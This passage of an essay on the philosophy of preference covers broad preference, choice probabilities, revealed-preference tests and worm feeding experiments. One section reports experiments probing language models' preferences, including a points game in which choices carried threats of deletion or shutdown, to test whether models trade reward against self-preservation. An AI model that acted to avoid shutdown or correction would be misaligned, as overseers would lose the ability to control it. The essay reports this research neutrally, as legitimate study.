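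It is not clear what offer would test this preference. If someone had asked him two days ago, when both operations were still in the future, he would presumably have chosen the one-hour operation. If someone asks him now, the offer has to include the power to affect yesterday, which nobody has. But Romeo's case suggests that the offer does not have to be genuine, because what a person chooses depends on what she *believes* her options are. Suppose that the patient became convinced that a lever by his bed settled which operation he had been booked for, even in the past. He would pull it towards the ten-hour operation. People do something similar when they pray for good news while opening a letter that was written days ago. If the definition concerns what someone would choose when she believes that she has the choice, it can cover preferences about the weather, elections and the past.

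This repair fails if a person's belief that she has the choice would itself change what she does. An aunt at a singing competition wants her nephew to win, although she can hear that another boy is better. If the organisers asked her to judge between the two boys, she would choose the better singer, because she takes a judge's duty seriously. She would do so every time, so her preference would not even "typically" cause her to choose her nephew. Similarly, Marty might refuse to press a button that made Clinton president, because he thinks the voters should decide. And a man who wants his friend to visit of her own accord can't get what he wants by accepting an offer to arrange the visit.

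Broome could reply that the aunt's wish still pulls her towards her nephew and that her sense of duty pulls harder. But if such a pull were enough for a broad preference, the cyclist would have broad preferences in both directions, since his desire pulls him towards the car while his intention takes him to the bicycle. The definition would then no longer determine which option the state favours overall.

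Another reply is that the offer changes the options. As a spectator, the aunt compares her nephew winning with the other boy winning. As a judge, she compares a win through her favouritism with a fair win, and she can prefer the fair one without any change in what she wanted as a spectator. This seems right, but it leaves her original preference without a test, because she can't choose for her nephew to win without her intervention.

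So Broome's claim probably needs an exception. It holds for most preferences that guide people's actions and, if imagined offers count, for many that don't. But some people want a more than b but would not choose a even if they could. Their hopes, their relief at the news and how they weigh evidence about the result are better signs of that preference than any choice.

### Can economists do without minds?

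Many economists would answer that this concerns a different notion of preference from theirs. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that economics and psychology address different questions and use different evidence. On their view, economic models use utilities and probabilities to summarise and predict choices, so only choices can confirm or refute them. If Dora and Emma make the same choice in every bet on the coin, a model that treats them alike includes everything it was meant to capture.

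But the two women will not always choose alike. Suppose both take a course in statistics. Dora learns that past tosses don't affect the next one and stops betting on tails, while Emma, who already knew this, keeps betting on tails. An economist who had recorded only their earlier bets could not have predicted the difference. Gul and Pesendorfer could add the later bets to the data, but only after the difference had appeared. Hausman makes a similar point about investors. When a company settles a lawsuit, economists can predict that investors will change their minds about its shares, because preferences among shares depend on beliefs about what the shares will yield. Without that link between preference and belief, economists could explain a choice only by saying that the agent preferred what she chose.

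Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend a general version of this argument. *Behaviourism*, in their sense, is the view that preferences and beliefs are only constructs that redescribe people's behaviour. *Mentalism* is the view that they are real phenomena, as electrons and electromagnetic fields are. Physicists detect electrons by their effects but do not think that electrons *are* those effects. Economists can likewise treat choices as evidence of preferences and beliefs without equating them. Dietrich and List think that mentalism fits the best scientific practice. They also reject the opposite extreme, the radical neuroeconomic view that behaviour should be explained by brain processes. On their account, preferences belong to the level of psychology, so an economist can cite them without knowing which neurons are involved.

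The mentalists have good evidence that economists need beliefs, but it is less clear whether they also need preferences to be mental. Johanna Thoma (*In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory*, 2021) concedes that economists have to take account of how agents see their options, and calls for a limited mentalism about this. She holds, however, that once the options are described this way, preferences can still be patterns in choice. On her approach, Romeo's act no longer suggests that he preferred death to a life with Juliet. He thought he was choosing between death and a life without her, so his choice reveals a preference for death over such a life. If he had been unsure whether she was dead, the economist would describe waiting as a gamble between a life with her and a life without her.

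This deals with Romeo, but it depends heavily on how the options are described. Thoma also argues that decision theory is not continuous with everyday explanations of behaviour, because it describes the objects of preference in such fine detail that they no longer depend on context. Hausman replies in his textbook chapter that she overstates the importance of an idealisation. He maintains that preferences in economics, like ordinary ones, are subjective states that combine with beliefs to cause choices. They differ mainly in being *total*, so that the aunt's sense of duty and the cyclist's concern for his health are already part of the evaluation. The encyclopedia's entry treats it as an open question whether economists use the everyday notion of preference or a separate theoretical one.

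Francesco Guala's *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019) sides with neither camp. He thinks that preferences are belief-dependent dispositions to choose, and that their causal basis is *multiply realisable*, meaning that different mechanisms can produce the same disposition. A wine glass and a dry biscuit are both fragile, although their microscopic structures have little in common. Similarly, one customer may buy the same brand of coffee every week because she has compared it with the others, another out of habit, and a firm because of a rule in its purchasing handbook. Guala thinks this explains why economists are reluctant to say what preferences are. For many purposes, they need to know only how the disposition responds to prices and information, not which mechanism produces it.

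Guala's account fits much of economics better than either pure behaviourism or a theory that requires the same mental state behind every choice. It is also close to Broome's broad preference, but it gives belief an explicit role and does not require the disposition to have a mental basis. However, the different mechanisms it allows can lead to different choices when circumstances change. The customer who compared the brands will probably switch if she learns that hers has got worse, while the customer who buys from habit may not notice. The basis also matters for the cyclist, whose disposition to take the bicycle rests on an intention. To find out whether he *wants* to cycle more than drive, one has to ask about that basis, which Guala's economist can ignore.

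## A pigeon that circles left: how much order a preference needs

Guala's habitual coffee buyer is at least predictable. Pettit holds that a creature could behave so chaotically that it had no preferences, even if one of its mental states fitted the definition of broad preference. Broome thinks a preference needs very little order. He says that a pigeon that nearly always circles to the left prefers circling left, however chaotic the rest of its behaviour is.

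"Chaotic" could describe the choice itself or everything else the creature does. Broome's pigeon is orderly about which way it turns and disorderly about the rest. The opposite case would be a punctual woman with firm opinions on most subjects who picks between soup and salad at random. She has no preference between the two dishes, but she still has her other preferences. It is harder to say whether disorder everywhere else can undermine an orderly choice.

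### One orderly habit in a chaotic life

Suppose someone watches the pigeon circle 20 times and sees it go left 19 times. A bird that was equally likely to turn either way would go left at least that often in only about one series in 50,000. The rest of the time, the pigeon pecks at grain one minute and gravel the next, flies towards the cat and sleeps at odd hours.

The record is good evidence that the bird is disposed to go left, but a broad preference also needs a mental cause. If the bird turns left because one wing is shorter than the other, it has no broad preference. A learned habit is more plausibly a mental cause. B. F. Skinner's *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948) describes hungry pigeons that received food at regular intervals whatever they did. One of them developed a habit of turning anticlockwise about its cage between deliveries. If a habit of this kind is a mental state,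 that bird had a broad preference for turning left.

It is less clear whether such a bird also *wants* to go left more than right, but chaos in the rest of its life does not seem to rule this out. A man with advanced dementia might confuse day with night, put his shoes in the fridge and be unable to follow a conversation, yet take the green blanket rather than the brown one every evening. He looks for it when it is in the wash, and he calms down when he has it. His family would rightly have no doubt that he prefers the green blanket.

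However, this man's behaviour is more ordered than the pigeon's. He searches for the blanket and is calmer with it, collateral connections that the hypnotised man with the blue vial lacked. Without them, the man with the blanket would take the green one whenever someone held out both, but he would never look for it or mind getting the other. He would still have a broad preference, but his family could reasonably wonder whether he cared which blanket he had.

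The same test applies to the pigeon. If someone put a barrier on its left, it might squeeze past or learn to peck a key that opened a left-hand passage, and it would then be reasonable to say that it wants to circle left. But its behavior would be orderly in how it dealt with barriers and keys, as well as in which way it turned. If it just turned left whenever both ways were open, it would have a preference only in the broad sense.

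So Broome is right that a preference can survive in a chaotic life. The pigeon can respond erratically to grain, gravel and cats and still prefer to turn left. But "however chaotic the rest of its behaviour" is too strong for ordinary preference if the rest includes what the bird does to get its left turn. Pettit's claim is most plausible for a creature whose disorder extends to that behaviour too, so that it has a tendency to choose, but the state behind that tendency affects its behaviour in no other way.

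A theory based only on choices also has difficulty with the pigeon. Brandom (2011), in *What Do Expressions of Preference Express?*, sets out a view on which choices reveal preferences if they "hang together", meaning that someone could assign utilities to the options so that the agent is always disposed to choose the one with the highest utility. If only turns count, an observer can assign 1 to left and 0 to right and ignore the odd lapse. If everything the pigeon does has to fit one assignment, there may be none that works. Whether the view supports Broome or Pettit therefore depends on which of the pigeon's choices have to hang together.

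### Three diners who take soup half the time

Choices themselves can be disordered in several ways, which we can't tell apart just by counting the choices. Suppose Carl, Fay and Greg each took soup on half of last year's working days and salad on the other half. Carl tossed a coin every day. Fay ate soup all winter and salad all summer. Greg took whichever dish was nearer the till, and the kitchen changed their order from day to day.

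Carl's choices are *random*. He may be indifferent between soup and salad, or he may never have compared them, but he has no stable tendency to choose one over the other.

Fay's choices *drift* over the year. On any day in January she wants soup more than salad, and on any day in July she wants salad more. Her choices look disorderly only if you ignore the dates. By definition, a broad preference doesn't have to last all year, and ordinary preferences change too.

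Greg's choices depend on an *irrelevant feature*, the position of the dish. He has no preference between soup and salad, but anyone who knows where the dishes are can predict his lunch perfectly. People can disagree about which features are irrelevant. If Greg had a bad knee, the nearer dish would save him a painful step, and his choice would make sense. But he has no such reason, and he would be surprised to learn that he chooses by position.

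An observer can tell the three apart by changing the conditions. Swapping the dishes changes what Greg takes but not what Fay takes. Fay gives the same answer when asked twice in one week, while Carl's second answer is as uncertain as his first.

Drift becomes a more serious problem as it speeds up. Suppose a creature's tastes change every tenth of a second, although it needs a full second to reach for anything. At each moment it is in a state that favours soup or salad, but the state is gone before the creature can act. On David Lewis's account, a disposition depends on what would happen if the underlying property *stayed* long enough to produce the response, so the creature is disposed to choose soup at one moment and salad at the next. It might then have many broad preferences and never act on any of them.

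This is probably the best case for Pettit. The creature can't pursue soup, plan for it or be disappointed for long when there is none, so it is hard to see what its wanting soup would consist of. Broome could answer that the creature's states don't meet his definition, because a state that always vanishes before the choice does not "typically" cause anything. That seems the more natural reading, but it means that even broad preference needs some order, since the state has to last until the choice is made.

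### Choice probabilities

Most people are less random than Carl but not perfectly consistent. They choose one dish more often than the other when offered the same pair many times. Psychologists and economists therefore work with *choice probabilities*. P(a, b) is the probability that the agent chooses a when offered a and b. If the pigeon goes left 95 per cent of the time, P(left, right) is 0.95.

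A natural proposal is that someone prefers a to b if P(a, b) is greater than one half. It is more generous than Broome's definition, because a state that leads to a in 51 cases out of 100 hardly "typically" causes that choice. But it gives a simple way to check for order. *Weak stochastic transitivity* is the counterpart of ordinary transitivity for probabilities:

If P(a, b) ≥ ½ and P(b, c) ≥ ½, then P(a, c) ≥ ½.

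An agent can satisfy this and still make many inconsistent choices. Suppose she chooses soup over salad 60 per cent of the time, salad over rolls 60 per cent of the time and soup over rolls 70 per cent of the time. On many days her choices will be inconsistent, but the choices she makes most often between each pair are consistent, and they rank soup first, salad second and rolls last.

One common explanation of such choices is a fixed ranking with noise on top. In the logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, each option has a utility u, and a random shock disturbs it whenever the agent chooses. The agent takes the option that comes out highest at that moment. If s measures the size of the shocks, then

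P(a, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b))/s)).

If the two utilities are equal, the agent chooses each option with probability one half. If a is better by 1 and s is 1, she chooses a about 73 per cent of the time. With s at 0.5 she chooses it about 88 per cent of the time, and as s shrinks towards zero her choices approach perfect consistency. Weak stochastic transitivity always holds in this model, because she chooses the option with the higher utility more than half the time.

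The formula also shows why the frequency of a choice is a poor measure of how much someone wants something. An agent with a utility gap of 4 and shocks of size 2 chooses a just as often as an agent with a gap of 1 and shocks of size 0.5. The first may want soup badly but be very distracted, while the second may be attentive but care only a little. A pigeon that goes left 95 per cent of the time could be like either agent.

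### Transitive rankings that add up to a cycle

A person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without having intransitive preferences. Suppose a woman has three moods, each of which holds a third of the time. In one she ranks three dishes abc, best first, in another bca, and in the third cab.

| Her ranking | Choice from a and b | Choice from b and c | Choice from c and a |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | a | b | a |
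| bca | b | b | c |
| cab | a | c | c |
| Majority | a, two-thirds | b, two-thirds | c, two-thirds |

She chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, although each of her rankings is transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same pattern in voting in the eighteenth century, with three voters instead of three moods. Like Fay, she has a definite preference whenever someone asks her.

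An observer can detect the moods by asking the woman about all three pairs in one sitting, before her mood changes. Her answers will then never be circular. Someone else might have the same two-thirds tendencies but settle each pair independently, as if by tossing three loaded coins. All three coins land on their likelier side in 8 sittings out of 27, and all three land on the other side in 1 out of 27. Both results are cycles, so this person's answers are circular a third of the time.

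Even without such sittings, the probabilities limit what moods can explain. In any ranking, at most two of the statements "a beats b", "b beats c" and "c beats a" are true. If the woman always has some ranking, and her moods don't depend on which pair she is offered, P(a, b), P(b, c) and P(c, a) can't add up to more than 2. In the example they add up to exactly 2. If each were 70 per cent, they would add up to 2.1, which no mixture of rankings could produce.

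Purely random choices can also form cycles. Suppose Carl tosses a fair coin to choose between soup and salad, another for salad and rolls, and a third for soup and rolls. Of the eight equally likely results, six fit a ranking and two are cycles, so Carl's choices form a cycle a quarter of the time. His preferences aren't intransitive, because he has none between these dishes.

People with a firm ranking will also produce some cycles if they sometimes slip. Suppose someone ranks the dishes abc and makes a mistake in each choice with probability e, independently of the others. Her choices form a cycle if she slips only when choosing between a and c, or if she gets that choice right and slips on the other two. The probability of a cycle is e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e). If she slips one time in ten, 9 per cent of her triples are cycles. If she slips half the time, her choices are coin tosses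 and the rate is 25 per cent, the same as Carl's. A few cycles are therefore weak evidence against a stable ranking, while a rate near a quarter suggests that the ranking, if there is one, has almost no influence on the choices.

### Perfect order with several explanations

These methods treat a departure from the usual pattern as noise, a mood or a mistake. But a pigeon that turns right once in twenty flights may like an occasional change. Behaviour alone may not show which explanation is right, and this difficulty remains even if the behaviour is perfectly orderly.

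Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) states this problem mathematically. It splits an agent into a *reward function* R, which measures how much the agent values each outcome or act, and a *planner* p, which turns those values into behaviour. With a rational planner, the agent does what it values most; with an irrational one, it may do something else. The agent's *policy* π is what it would do in every possible situation. A planner and reward function together fit the agent if p(R) = π.

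Suppose a pigeon's policy is always to circle left. Several combinations of values and planner fit this policy. The pigeon might value circling left and be rational, value circling *right* and always do what it values least, or value nothing and have a planner that goes left regardless. More observation won't help us choose between these explanations, because the policy already includes everything the bird would ever do.

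The obvious reply is that the first explanation is simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any pair that fits must be at least about as complex as the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function gives back the policy. But pairs hardly more complex than the policy are easy to build. In one such pair, the reward function gives 1 to whatever act the policy prescribes and 0 to every other act, and the planner picks the act with the highest reward. Building this pair from the policy takes the same few extra lines of program however complicated the agent is.

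The perverse pair reverses the sign of the rewards and has the planner pick the lowest, which adds almost no complexity. The third pair uses the policy itself as the planner and sets every reward to zero. All three are at most a fixed amount more complex than the simplest possible explanation, so we can't reliably choose between them by favoring simplicity.

It may even count against the right answer when the agent is a person. A realistic account of Ana would separate the lunches she wanted from those she took because she was tired, misread the menu or gave in to a habit. That takes more information than a list of her lunches, so the account is likely to be longer than one in which she always wanted exactly what she took.

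Which pair we choose matters if we want to help the agent. For example, a keeper who accepted the perverse explanation would build the pigeon an aviary where it could only turn right.

In practice, people choose between such explanations by assuming things about how minds work. They assume that an animal struggling against a barrier is not getting what it wants, and that someone who groans after making a choice has probably made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer needs these assumptions and can't get them from the behaviour itself. A functionalist would also look inside the bird. If a damaged balance organ produced the turning whatever else was going on in the bird's brain, the third explanation would be much more likely. The theorem does not cover such evidence, because it starts from the policy alone. But the functionalist still has to say which inner states count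 as wants, and for that she relies on assumptions about what wants normally do.

So Broome's verdict on the pigeon is less direct than it sounds. A bird that nearly always circles left probably does prefer to, but the regularity supports that conclusion only together with the background belief that animals don't normally do the opposite of what they want.

### Language models that pick the first option

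Researchers can separate the kinds of disorder more easily in a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, than in a pigeon, because they can offer the model the same choice many times and change one detail at a time. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had each model begin the one it chose. They define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, and they leave open whether the models have experiences. Their study therefore measured choice-dispositions, since a broad preference would also need a mental state.

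They found considerable order. Most models were more inclined to choose the shorter of two versions of a task when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. More capable models also tended to have fewer cycles in their choices. On a set of questions mostly taken from Quora, the correlation between capability and cycling was −0.67.

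The order in which the options appeared also had a large effect. Wang and colleagues estimated this effect separately from each model's ranking of the tasks. It was largest when Llama 3.3 70B chose between pieces of professional work. If the model otherwise ranked two options equally, the odds favoured the first by 257 to 1. Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards the second option by about 40 to 1. Models that reasoned before answering tended to have smaller biases.

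A model like this is in the same position as Greg. Because the experimenters shuffle the order, a model that always picks the first option in effect chooses between the tasks at random, and about a quarter of its triples will be cycles. When Wang and colleagues left out the most biased models, the correlation for the Quora questions weakened to −0.60. For the professional tasks it was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models. They prefer the figures for all 20 models because they consider the choices incoherent whatever causes the cycles. That is fair if the question is whether a model ranks the tasks. But cycles caused by position bias aren't evidence of erratic behaviour, since a model that always picks the first option is completely predictable.

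Other tests have been less favourable to the models. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 statements describing outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, each with more of what made the outcome desirable than the last. If Ana chooses soup over rolls, she should also choose a better soup over rolls. Ajayi and colleagues compared every version with 30 other statements and checked whether it won at least as often as the less desirable version before it. On average, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-version series passed this check at every step. The figure ranged from 10.1 per cent for a model without the later stages of training to 80.1 per cent for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Larger models did not reliably do better, and GPT-5.4-Mini beat the full-sized GPT-5.4.

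These models usually chose decisively in any one comparison, and when they saw two versions of the same statement side by side, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time. But their choices were inconsistent with one another. The test is strict, however, because one small dip makes a whole series fail. It also misses position bias. Ajayi and colleagues showed each pair equally often in both orders, so if a model always picked the first option, each option would win exactly half the time at every step. A level series counts as a pass, so the model would get a perfect score. It would do badly only in the side-by-side comparisons, where it would be right half the time.

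In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) looked for trade-offs in a game where eight models were told to win points by choosing 1, 2 or 3. In most versions, choosing 3 earned the most points but also brought a threat, such as deletion or less computing power, at a strength from 0 to 10. In one version, choosing 2 earned free time instead. The researchers counted a preference as coherent if the choices changed, smoothly or sharply, as the stakes rose. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and threat or reward met that standard, and 26 showed no trade-off. But in some of those 26, the choices were perfectly steady. Claude 4.1 Opus, for example, did not change its choices at all as the threat of shutdown grew. A model that keeps taking the points as the threat grows may be following its instructions or may not care about the threat, but its choices are still orderly.

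A model can also keep a stable ranking while irrelevant features change how strongly it favours an option. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments and, for some of them, read the internal scores that determine the probability of each answer. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive. But moving an option, or adding a clearly worse third investment, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. These changes affected the ranking only when the model was close to indifferent.

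Llama 3.3 70B resembles Broome's pigeon in having a strong, simple regularity, which holds whatever the tasks are. But circling left is one of the pigeon's options, whereas the model's options are tasks, and being first is only a task's position on the page. The habit is less consistent in some other models. Llama 3.1 8B leaned slightly towards the second of two questions but strongly towards the first of two professional tasks, and Sonnet 4.6 showed the same switch.

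An experimenter could test whether a model has anything like a preference for the first position by making the position itself something to choose. For example, she might let the model do a little extra work to decide which task is listed first. If it did nothing to secure the position, it would be like a voter who ticks the top name on every ballot paper without caring whose name it is. A pigeon that pecks a key to open the left-hand passage gives more evidence of a preference, because it takes an extra step in order to turn left.

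## Worms and random shoppers: behaviour that satisfies the axioms

A pigeon with one steady habit shows far less order than decision theory requires, because the coherence axioms apply to all of an agent's choices together. Economists have an exact test of whether a set of purchases is consistent in this sense, and researchers have applied it to children, adults and worms. If passing the test were enough for genuine preference, we could find out what an agent prefers without considering its intentions, beliefs or feelings.

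### A consistency test for purchases

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and oranges. On Monday apples cost £2 each and oranges £1, and she buys four apples and two oranges. On Tuesday apples cost £1 and oranges £2, and she buys two apples and four oranges. She spends £10 each day, but each basket would have cost only £8 on the other day.

On Monday she could have spent her £10 on three apples and four oranges, which is Tuesday's basket plus an apple. If she would rather have more fruit than less, she must have preferred Monday's basket to Tuesday's. By the same reasoning, her choice on Tuesday shows that she preferred Tuesday's basket to Monday's.

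The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, forbids this. Write p_t for the prices on occasion t, x_t for the bundle she buys and p_t · x_t for its cost. Her purchase directly reveals a preference for x_t over x_s if she could have afforded x_s at the time, that is, if p_t · x_t ≥ p_t · x_s. Her purchases reveal a preference indirectly if a chain of such comparisons leads from x_t to x_s. GARP requires the following:

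If her purchases reveal a preference for x_t over x_s, directly or indirectly, then p_s · x_s ≤ p_s · x_t.

So when she buys x_s, x_t must cost at least as much. The chains account for transitivity, which comparing purchases two at a time would miss. "Preference" here includes indifference.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices from ordinary budgets satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous and increasing utility function fits the choices (*Ever since Allais*, 2021). A function fits if each bundle the shopper bought has at least as much utility as anything else she could have afforded. "Increasing" means that more is better. Without this requirement, no purchases could fail the test, because a function that gives every bundle the same utility fits any purchases.

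To find a suitable function, one looks for a utility u_t for each purchase and a positive number λ_t, roughly what an extra pound was worth to her that day, such that for every pair of purchases

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t (p_t · x_s − p_t · x_t).

If x_s would have saved her money on occasion t, it must have less utility than what she bought. For the shopper with the two baskets, each basket would have been £2 cheaper on the occasion she bought the other, so u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. As *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out, these are finitely many linear inequalities, so a computer can check them. When GARP holds, they have a solution, and the utility of any other bundle x can be set at the smallest value of u_t + λ_t (p_t · x − p_t · x_t) over all occasions t.

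Few people are perfectly consistent over many purchases, and Afriat also proposed a measure of how far someone falls short. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) defines it by weakening the comparisons, so that a purchase reveals a preference over another bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent, where e is a number between 0 and 1. With e at 0.9, spending £10 reveals a preference only over bundles that cost £9 or less. *Afriat's efficiency index* is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear (strictly, the upper limit of such values).

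For the two baskets the index is 0.8. If e is any higher, the £8 basket is cheaper than the reduced budget on both days and the contradiction remains. At 0.8 the reduced budget is exactly £8, so her purchases could come from indifference. Her purchases therefore count as consistent only if we allow her to waste up to a fifth of her budget. If each basket had cost £9.90 on the other day, the index would be 0.99, and we might attribute the inconsistency to rounding.

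The index can miss a violation, as *Revealed Rationality* warns. Suppose she had spent £11 on Tuesday, on three apples and four oranges. That basket would have cost £10 on Monday, exactly what she spent on the basket she chose that day. Monday's basket would have cost only £8 on Tuesday, so her choices violate GARP. But once e is slightly below 1, Monday's purchase no longer reveals anything about Tuesday's basket, so the contradiction disappears and the index is 1.

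### Shoppers who throw darts

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker asked what would happen if shoppers chose at random. Each shopper picks a random point on her *budget line*, the set of bundles that cost exactly her whole income. Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, calculates the average purchase. A shopper with income I who spends a share s of it on a good with price p buys sI/p units. If all shares from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the average share is one half, so the average purchase is I/(2p).

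One kind of utility maximiser buys the same amount. Suppose a woman's utility is the quantity of the first good multiplied by the quantity of the second, a simple Cobb-Douglas function. If she spends m of her income I on the first good and the rest on the second, her utility is m(I − m) divided by the product of the two prices. This is greatest when m is half her income, so she buys I/(2p) of the first good, where p is its price.

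A large enough crowd of dart throwers therefore satisfies GARP on average, whatever the budgets, although nobody in it prefers any bundle to any other. With an income of 100, they buy an average of 25 units of a good when its price is 2, 50 when it is 1 and 12.5 when it is 4. Peck's simulated crowd came fairly close, with averages of 22.7, 42.6 and 14.5, but four of the 14 individuals he lists bought less of the good after its price fell from 2 to 1. He also shows that the result holds when some shares of income are more likely than others, as long as their distribution has an average and does not depend on prices or income.

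Becker meant this as a defence of economics, since it showed that demand falls when prices rise even if shoppers are not rational. Economists more often defend their models by arguing that people's choices can be explained as if they consciously maximised something, even though they do not. *Random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (Moscati and Tubaro, 2009) examines this "as if" argument. Becker's result weakens it, because the same average choices can be explained as if people chose at random.

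*Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) concludes that Becker's proof, which depends only on budgets, gives no reason to keep assuming that people maximise utility, and that we can't infer what is good for people from what they buy. Becker would have disliked this conclusion. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recounts an earlier objection by the economist Israel Kirzner that Becker had not really eliminated rationality, partly because he assumed that consumers take prices as given. That may be a fair complaint about a theory of markets, but it doesn't show that consumers who choose by throwing darts have preferences.

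Even if a crowd is not an agent, and its average should not be expected to reveal a preference, a single person can behave like that average. Suppose a man looks after his neighbour's cats and birds while she is in hospital, and she has told him to spend half the money she left on cat food and half on birdseed. He does so every week, whatever the prices, so he buys exactly I/(2p) of each. He will pass any GARP test with an index of 1, but his perfect consistency comes from her rule. He may not care at all how much seed he buys compared with cat food, and if she rings to say that two-thirds should go on seed, he will change the split without regret. Like the cyclist who would rather drive, he has an intention that produces his choices, so he has a broad preference for the bundles he buys.

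### How easy is the test?

A single dart thrower may also pass by luck, and her chance of passing depends on the budgets. In the example of the two days in the fruit shop, assuming she can buy fractions of an apple, Monday's budget line runs from no apples to five and Tuesday's from no apples to ten, and they cross at three and a third apples. She violates GARP only if she lands to the right of the crossing on Monday, where the bundles would have been cheaper on Tuesday, and to the left of it on Tuesday. Each has a probability of one third, so a shopper with no preferences passes this test eight times out of nine.

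If the budget lines never cross, for example because income has risen while prices stayed the same, a random shopper always passes. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, used Becker's random shoppers to build a general check. A program simulates many of them facing the same budgets as the real subjects. According to R Documentation's *bronars*, the share who violate the axiom is the test's *power*, its chance of detecting random choice. In the fruit shop the power is one ninth. Tolerating an index below 1 lowers it further, because more random shoppers then pass.

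Power matters because the usual procedure presumes that a shopper is rational until she violates GARP. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) reverse the burden of proof. They presume that she behaves randomly, and count her as approximately maximising utility only if her choices are too consistent for random behaviour.

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports a large experiment in the Netherlands that gave people a much harder test than the fruit shop. In each of 25 rounds, a computer drew a random budget line, and the subject chose a point on it to divide tokens between a blue account and a red one. Consistency scores varied markedly, both between social groups and within them. A 2011 version of the paper reported that people with more income and education were more consistent than those with less, men more than women, and the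 young more than the old. Households whose score was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, even after adjustment for current income, education, family structure and other factors.

The association with wealth suggests that the score measures something useful, though it doesn't show that consistency makes people richer. Choi and colleagues treat the score as a measure of decision quality, but it would be a poor measure of whether somebody has preferences. An older man who loses track of the prices by round 20 may still know what he wants. Someone who put every token in the blue account for all 25 rounds would score a perfect 1. She might have a reason to favour blue, or she might be like Greg, who takes whichever dish is nearer the till.

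### A worm with 302 neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a microscopic roundworm that eats bacteria. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, designed a GARP test for it. The two goods were the bacteria *Comamonas*, on which the worms grow fast, and *Bacillus simplex*, on which they grow a little more slowly. A vacuum clamp held each worm by the middle on a small chip, at the boundary between two streams of liquid, one with each food. The worm could swing its head freely from one stream to the other. It swallows by contracting its throat, and electrodes recorded each contraction, or pump.

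A worm's pumps served as its budget, since a pump used in one stream can't be used in the other. A worm swallows more bacteria per pump when the bacteria are denser, so the researchers set the price of a food at 1 divided by its density. Seven combinations of densities gave seven budget lines. Each worm fed for 12 minutes on only one combination, because a full worm might have chosen differently. Some worms had spent the previous day among patches of both foods, while the others had eaten standard laboratory bacteria.

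The worms ate less of a food when its price went up. With both foods at the same density, the two groups spent more than half their pumps on *Comamonas*, and the experienced group favoured it more strongly. But if the researchers diluted the *Comamonas* enough, the worms spent most of their pumps on *B. simplex*. The average choices on the seven lines contained no violation of GARP in either group. A standard utility function for human consumers fitted them well:

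U = (βH^ρ + (1 − β)M^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where H and M are the amounts of *Comamonas* and *B. simplex*, β is the weight on *Comamonas*, and ρ is higher the more readily one food can replace the other.

Random choice would pass 87 per cent of the time on these seven budget lines, so it is not very impressive that the worms passed. To meet this objection, Katzen and colleagues used the 11 lines of an earlier experiment, *GARP for Kids*, which compared children aged 7 and 11 with undergraduates. Random choice passes only 6 per cent of the time on those lines. They fitted a curve to the share of pumps that the worms spent on *Comamonas* at each ratio of densities, and used it to predict what worms would choose on the 11 lines. The predicted choices also contained no violations, but worms have not actually made these choices.

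The predictions could hardly have failed, for a reason that Katzen and colleagues prove themselves. With two foods, a violation requires the worm to eat more *Comamonas* on the line where that food is relatively less dense, much as the shopper bought more apples on the day they cost more. Where two lines cross, the line on which *Comamonas* is relatively denser also has it at a higher absolute density. If the worm devotes at least as large a share of its pumps to *Comamonas* on that line, it must swallow more of it. So any creature whose share for a food never falls as that food becomes relatively denser will satisfy GARP on every possible set of budgets.

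Even a worm that can't taste anything would satisfy the axioms. If it swings its head evenly, it makes half its pumps in each stream whatever they contain, so it eats an amount of each food equal to 1/(2 × price), as Becker's average shopper would. The real worms' shares changed with the densities and with experience, and it is these changes, not the absence of GARP violations, that show the worms tell the foods apart.

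The averaging raises a further doubt, because each worm saw only one budget line and so could not have violated GARP on its own. The utility function describes an average worm, and an average can be orderly even when the individuals' choices are not, as in Becker's crowd. Katzen and colleagues claimed in the title of a 2021 preprint that worms choose "exactly as if maximizing economic utility", but they dropped "exactly" from the published title.

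One public reviewer of the preprint of *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* wondered whether simple mechanisms of smell and taste could explain the results without any economics. Another objected that nobody knew what the worms were trying to maximise. The published paper concedes that GARP can't settle this. The worms ate from both streams, but they should have fed from only one if they were maximising the amount of *Comamonas*, the total amount of food or, on a simple model, their growth. They may benefit from variety or from checking the other stream for something better, or they may be unable to stop swinging their heads.

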